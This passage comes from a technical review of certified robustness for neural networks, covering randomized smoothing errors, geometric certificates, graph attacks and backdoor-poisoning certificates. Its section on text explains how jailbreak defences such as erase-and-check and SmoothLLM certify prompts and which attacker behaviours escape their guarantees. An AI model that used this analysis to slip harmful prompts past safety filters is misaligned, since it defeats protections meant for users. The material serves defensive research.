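For images with whole-number brightness levels, the remedy needs little extra computation. The program treats rounding to whole levels as the first step of the base classifier. If a brightness level is 128 and the noise is 3.4, the sum of 131.4 rounds to 131, the same result as adding rounded noise of 3 to 128. The program can therefore draw whole-number noise with the right probabilities and add it without rounding error. The usual certificate then applies to every altered image with whole-number levels.

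### Weak random numbers

The bound α also assumes that the noisy copies are independent and have the stated spread. Suppose a fault halves the noise, so that the program adds noise with σ = 0.25 while the formula uses σ = 0.5. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes for one class, the certifier reports a radius of 1.145, but the votes justify a radius of only 0.57. Lowering α would not help, because the fault affects every sample.

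A generator that repeats itself causes a different error. If it produces only 1,000 different noise patterns and uses each 100 times, the certifier counts a unanimous result as 100,000 independent votes when there are only 1,000. It then reports a radius of 3.81σ, although the evidence supports only 2.46σ.

Predictable noise is also unsafe, because the bound α holds only if the noise is independent of the choice of input. If the certifier always starts its generator from the same published number, an attacker can search for an input on which the resulting noisy copies give a misleading vote. Pranav Dahiya and colleagues have studied attackers who tamper with the generator. A cryptographic generator with a fresh secret starting value prevents outsiders from predicting the noise, but it doesn't prevent tampering by someone who controls the program.

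### Retrying and reusing samples

A correct program can produce misleading certificates if its user reruns it on an input until it issues a certificate. With α = 0.001, each attempt on a vulnerable input may have a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so the chance of at least one can reach 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000.

A user who makes several attempts at a certificate can correct for them by dividing α by the number of attempts, provided that number is fixed in advance. To keep the overall α at 0.001 over 100 attempts, each must use α = 0.00001, which reduces the radius from 1.145 to about 1.138. The extra computation is a bigger drawback than the smaller radius, and it would usually be better used on one larger sample.

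Using one set of noise patterns for a whole test set saves time, and the 0.1% limit still holds for each image if the images were chosen independently of the noise. But an unlucky set of patterns can affect many images at once, so the actual number of false certificates may vary much more, even though the expected number stays within the same limit. Confidence limits that assume independent errors therefore no longer apply.

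### Proofs that a second program can check

One safeguard for deterministic certificates is to have the verifier output a proof that a small, separate program checks. A fault in the verifier's search then produces a false certificate only if the checker accepts the faulty proof.

For the two-neuron network used earlier, the verifier could record the split on the sign of x1 − x2 and the multiplier β = 1 for the first case. The checker would confirm that the two cases cover the square and recompute the smallest margin in each, which it could do in exact fractions. It would not need a record of how the verifier found the split or the multiplier.

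A large branch-and-bound proof may have millions of cases and can take a lot of memory and time to store and check. Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to have a proof for every claim that a property holds. Checking a proof also does not remove the gap between the ideal network and the deployed one unless the proof accounts for the network's rounding.

### Errors outside the stated probability

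Only randomised certificates come with a stated error probability, which accounts for unlucky samples but not for faulty code or bad random numbers. A deterministic certificate has no sampling error, but the software that computes it can be just as faulty.

Suppose a software fault gives a vulnerable input a false certificate with probability 0.001. With α = 0.001, the total chance of a false certificate is at most 0.002. Lowering α to 0.000001 reduces this limit only to about 0.001, because the fault remains. The competition results do not give a realistic estimate of the probability of such faults, because the correct answers to most of the problems are unknown and the problems are not a random sample of what a deployed certifier would receive.

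## Threats outside the certified set

Even if the software has no errors, a certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set. An attacker can look for a change outside the set that people would overlook or accept. The attacker can also tamper with the training data before anyone runs the certifier.

### Small to a person, large in distance

Rotating or brightening a photograph slightly doesn't change what it shows, but it can alter thousands of colour values at once. The table gives the size of five changes to a colour image 32 pixels wide, with colour values from 0 to 1.

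| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1.73 |
| Brighten every value by 8 of 255 steps | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Brighten every value by 10% of the full range | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Cover a square of 5 × 5 pixels with a patch | up to 1 | up to 8.7 |
| Move a vertical edge between black and white by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 |

The last three changes are far outside the ℓ2 radii of 0.14 to 2 that researchers usually test. The gap grows with resolution. On an image 224 pixels wide, the 10% brightening has an ℓ2 length of 38.8. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in *TSS* that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

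Physical attacks are further still from the standard threat model. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, list spectacle frames and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and stickers that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attacker controls an object, while the camera, distance and light determine the pixels. An ℓp ball models this poorly because it excludes conspicuous stickers but lets the attacker set every pixel individually. The exact patch certificate described earlier covers stickers of one size and shape, provided they stay within the patch.

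ℓp distances cannot track what people notice in general, because they depend only on how large the changes are and not on where they fall. The same hundred changed pixels could be scattered as specks or arranged into a letter, and every ℓp distance would be the same. The first two rows of the table have almost equal ℓ2 lengths, but a white pixel on a dark background is probably much easier to spot than a slight brightening of the whole picture. Cullen and colleagues add that a radius of 2 means little without knowing the data, since a dataset might have many other clean images within that distance of an input or none at all. They also point out that present radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks.

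A better measure of similarity would help, but a certifier needs one that can be analysed mathematically. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning between images in this way. A second neural network could estimate whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool it and the classifier together.

### A deterministic certificate for rotation

Researchers can still widen the certified set to include particular changes that have only a few parameters. For example, the rotations of an image between −10° and 10° form a curve in the space of images, with the angle as the only parameter. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which encloses such a curve in a shape suitable for bound propagation.

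Super-DeepG cuts the range of angles into short intervals, for example of 1° each. For every pixel, it looks for two straight lines, as functions of the angle, that enclose the pixel's value throughout the interval. It first fits the lines to the values at a few sampled angles, which proves nothing about the angles in between. To correct the lower line, it divides the interval into N equal parts and measures how far the pixel's value is above the line at the middle of each part. If this gap changes by at most L per degree and the interval is w degrees wide, the gap anywhere in the interval is at least

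(smallest measured gap) − L·w/(2N).

With L = 0.5, w = 1 and N = 50, the subtracted term is 0.005. If the smallest measured gap is 0.001, the program lowers the line by 0.004, which makes the bound valid at every angle. It corrects the upper line in the same way, then passes both lines to CROWN, a linear-relaxation method, to bound the margin.

Super-DeepG certified 65% of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images for all rotations within 10°, against a clean accuracy of 74%, and took 1.9 seconds per image on a GPU. DeepG, the method it improves on, certified the same share in about 40 minutes per image, though on a CPU. On Tiny ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations within 5°, using a network not trained to withstand rotation.

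Three-dimensional camera movements are harder to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests networks from the verifier competition. On CIFAR-10, 69% of cases were provably robust when the camera rolled by up to 5° about its viewing direction, which only rotates the picture. The share fell to 10% when the camera tilted up or down by up to 5°, and to 7% when it turned sideways by the same amount. On traffic signs, the verifier proved no cases robust under any movement tested, but it timed out on 178 of them, so some of those networks may be more robust than these results show.

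### A smoothing certificate for brightness and rotation

TSS widens the certified set by adding noise to the parameter of a transformation instead of to each pixel. For example, a brightness change adds one number, b, to every colour value, so for a fixed image the classifier's answer is a function of b alone. If the program draws values of b from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and takes a vote, the ordinary smoothing theorem applies to this function, and the prediction is constant for every brightness change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

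With σ = 0.2 and 97.7% of the votes, the certificate covers brightness changes of up to 40% of the range. On an image 224 pixels wide, the largest such change has an ℓ2 length of 155. No certificate based on noise in each pixel covers changes of nearly that length, but the brightness certificate covers only changes that add the same amount to every value.

The argument works because two brightness changes in a row amount to one larger change, as long as no colour value is clipped at pure black or white. Rotations lack this property. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid positions, so the program blends neighbouring values, and rotating twice by 10° gives a slightly different image from rotating once by 20°. TSS samples many angles and uses a Lipschitz bound on how far any rotated image can be from the nearest sampled one. If the smoothing certificates at the sampled images have large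 enough radii, they also cover the images in between. TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet images this way for all rotations within 30°.

Each of these certificates applies to a stated family of changes. An attacker who rotates an image and also alters a few pixels may produce an input outside both the rotation set and the ℓ2 ball, and that input is certified only if a certificate covers the combination. Mangal and colleagues still see ℓp methods as the foundation for wider certificates. Both methods above support this view, since they reuse linear relaxation, Lipschitz bounds and smoothing.

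### Edits to graphs and text

Certificates for discrete data measure the size of an attack by the number of edits. In a graph, such as a collection of papers linked by citations, the attacker may add or remove a limited number of links to change how a neural network classifies the papers. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches for such edits with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the most damaging sets of edits, combines them and makes random changes. It lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, which suggests that earlier tests had overestimated robustness.

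Because this search needs no gradients, it can optimise any objective that a program can measure. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used it to reduce the share of nodes that receive a certificate, which leaves the user with fewer certified answers but does not refute any certificate.

Text certificates measure changes to the input in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. For language models, the usual concern is jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. The certificate typically covers a classifier that labels prompts harmful or harmless, so an attacker succeeds by getting a harmful prompt labelled harmless.

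Erase-and-check is the simplest of these defences. Suppose the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defence runs a safety filter on the prompt as received and on the versions with the last 1, 2, …, d tokens removed, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the defence rejects the prompt whatever the attacker adds. The proof does not cover harmful prompts that the filter misses without any addition. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that if the attacker's text is not a limited stretch at the end, the certificate no longer applies and the defence is only as good as the underlying model.

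Other defences classify many randomly altered copies of a prompt and take a vote. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), each copy keeps only a random selection of the tokens, and the certified radius is measured in token edits. Suppose an attacker may replace three tokens in a 100-token prompt. If each copy keeps ten tokens, about 73% of the copies include none of the replaced tokens, so the attacker can change at most 27% of the votes. A class with more than 77% of the votes is certain to keep its majority. If each copy keeps 20 tokens, the attacker can affect 49% of the copies, and the class needs more than 99% of the votes. Keeping more tokens makes the copies easier to classify but raises the share of votes needed for a certificate. The method cannot certify a classifier that reads the whole prompt.

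SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in copies of the prompt and checks whether the jailbreak still works on most of them. Its certificate depends on the extra assumption that the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* formally defines as ceasing to work once k or more of its characters change. Under this assumption, one can calculate the probability p that a single altered copy is harmless. If p = 0.8 and there are ten copies, the probability that at least half are harmless is 99.4%.

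*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a small share ε of the changed copies of an attack to still work. This is more plausible, but both the original and relaxed assumptions concern how fragile the attack is, which a defender can only learn from existing attacks. The proof doesn't cover an attack that is less fragile than assumed. The certificates for images described earlier don't depend on any such property of the attack.

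None of these guarantees covers free rewording, which can replace nearly every token while keeping the meaning. In the example with ten tokens per copy, a rewording that changes all 100 tokens affects every copy. Permitting 100 edits would not solve this, because the set would then include every text of that length, both harmful and harmless. A small number of edits does not guarantee a similar meaning either, since inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

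### Poisoned training data

The certificates described so far apply to a model that is already trained, so they cannot show that its training data were sound. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some training examples so that the model learns to respond to a trigger, such as a small mark, and later adds the trigger to an input. The model may then give the same wrong answer for all inputs close to that one, and so receive a valid certificate for it.

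In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) certify training and prediction together. Their perturbation set limits how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far each example may move, how its label may change, and how far the test input may move. The attacker may replace training examples but not add or remove any.

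The method draws a small random sample of the training data, adds noise to it, trains a model on the result and classifies a noisy copy of the test input. It repeats this with many samples and takes a vote. Sampling helps because any one sample leaves out most of the altered examples. If 1,200 of 60,000 examples are poisoned and each model trains on 50, a sample contains one poisoned example on average, and about 36% of samples contain none. Without sampling, the noise would have to hide all 1,200 alterations at once, and their combined ℓ2 length is up to 35 times that of a single alteration.

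In a test on handwritten ones and sevens, the earlier method RAB, which does not sample, certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the training data could be poisoned. Rose and Oprea still certified over 45% of test images at 2%, with each poisoned image altered by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1. However, a program that always answered "one" would be correct on about half of these images, and no poisoning could change its answer. The result shows that certification is possible with more poisoning than before, but not that the classifier is useful at that level.

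The method needs many models, 10,000 for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Noise helps only against small alterations. Once each example could move by a distance of 2, the certificates for the full set of ten digits were hardly better than those for unlimited changes to the same number of examples.

### A constant answer can be wrong

Even with a well-chosen perturbation set, a certificate shows only that the predicted class is constant across the set, not that it is correct. The constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues imagine returns one particular class with probability 0.75 on every input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives it a certified radius of about 0.34 everywhere, even where that class is wrong. The Shadow Attack, from *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), exploits this gap by producing adversarial examples that receive valid certificates.

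Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user gets. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to drop other protections, and they call the result "security theater". The word remains popular and appears, for example, in the title of *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026).

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, a claim that goes back to *Et Tu Certifications* (2023). If an input has a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker knows that searching within that distance is pointless and can start just outside it. They therefore recommend showing radii only to people with trusted access to the model. This is sensible but offers limited protection, because most certificates assume an attacker with full access to the model, who can run the certifier without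 permission. Even when the radius helps an attacker search, a valid certificate still rules out a successful attack within it.

### Certifying the input that arrives

The reply to this objection is the earlier argument for certifying each input as it arrives, which is that an attacker who stayed within the certified radius cannot have changed the prediction. Mangal and colleagues prove this with ℓp balls for a system that abstains whenever the certificate fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues give a more general form that also covers edits such as insertions.

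Let x be the clean original, x′ the input that arrives, and B(x) the set of inputs that the attacker can produce from x. The system does not know x, but it can consider every original from which the attacker could have produced x′:

B⁻¹(x′) = all inputs z for which x′ is in B(z).

Suppose the certifier proves that F(z) = F(x′) for every z in this reversed set. If the attacker stayed within the limit, then x′ is in B(x), so x is in the reversed set. Therefore F(x) = F(x′), and the attacker has not changed the prediction.

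For an ℓ2 ball, the inputs an attacker could produce from x are the same as the originals from which an attacker could have produced x, because distance is symmetric. For text, the two sets can differ. If the attacker may insert up to three tokens, the possible originals are the texts obtained by deleting up to three tokens from the received text. A received text of 100 tokens has at most 166,751 of these. A certificate covering further insertions would cover the wrong set, which is also much larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^19 ways to insert three more tokens. Erase-and-check applies the same reasoning to an attacker who can add up to d tokens only at the end, which leaves d + 1 possible originals.

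This argument needs further work before it applies to rotation certificates, which cover rotations of the image that the certifier receives. If an attacker has already rotated the image, rotating it back does not restore the original exactly, because interpolation has blurred it and the corners may be missing. The original may therefore be outside the certified set.

These certificates are still useful for testing, where the certifier starts from the clean image and the ordinary set B(x) is the right one. As with ℓp balls, certified accuracy is then a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Mangal and colleagues add the condition that the true class must not change within the set.

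The argument for certifying received inputs holds only if the attacker stayed within the assumed limit. If the attacker went beyond it, the system may still issue a valid certificate, and no one can tell from the received picture that this has happened.

Mangal et al. and Cullen et al. therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Cullen et al. accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to have a limited perturbation budget, but they doubt that a real defender knows this. Someone who can upload any file to a website has no such limit, unless a person checks the image and would reject a visibly altered one. Even then, the limit is on what a person notices, which ℓp distance measures badly. The proof is sound, but its main assumption, that the attacker is limited, seems hard to justify for most open systems.

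### Evidence of practical use

The published evidence suggests that certificates have had little practical use so far. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues, who favour certification, wrote that certified defences were "not widely adopted" and that companies deployed models despite their vulnerability. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues described certification research projects as still at a low level of technology readiness. They suggest that some small organisations might satisfy auditors simply by recording certificates. They add that the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, call for continuous monitoring of many risks, and that a certified radius could be only one part of this monitoring.

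Aviation is a more promising setting. Super-DeepG comes from researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who want to verify neural networks that detect runways during landing. They are mainly concerned with normal operation, where the camera's angle and position vary without any attacker. The geometry of a landing approach restricts these variations, so a limit on the perturbation set is much easier to justify than a limit on what an attacker might do.

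This work is research towards a runway detector and does not constitute regulatory approval of one. The published experiments test classifiers on digits and small photographs, while a runway detector also has to locate the runway in the image. The Super-DeepG paper names object detection as the next step.
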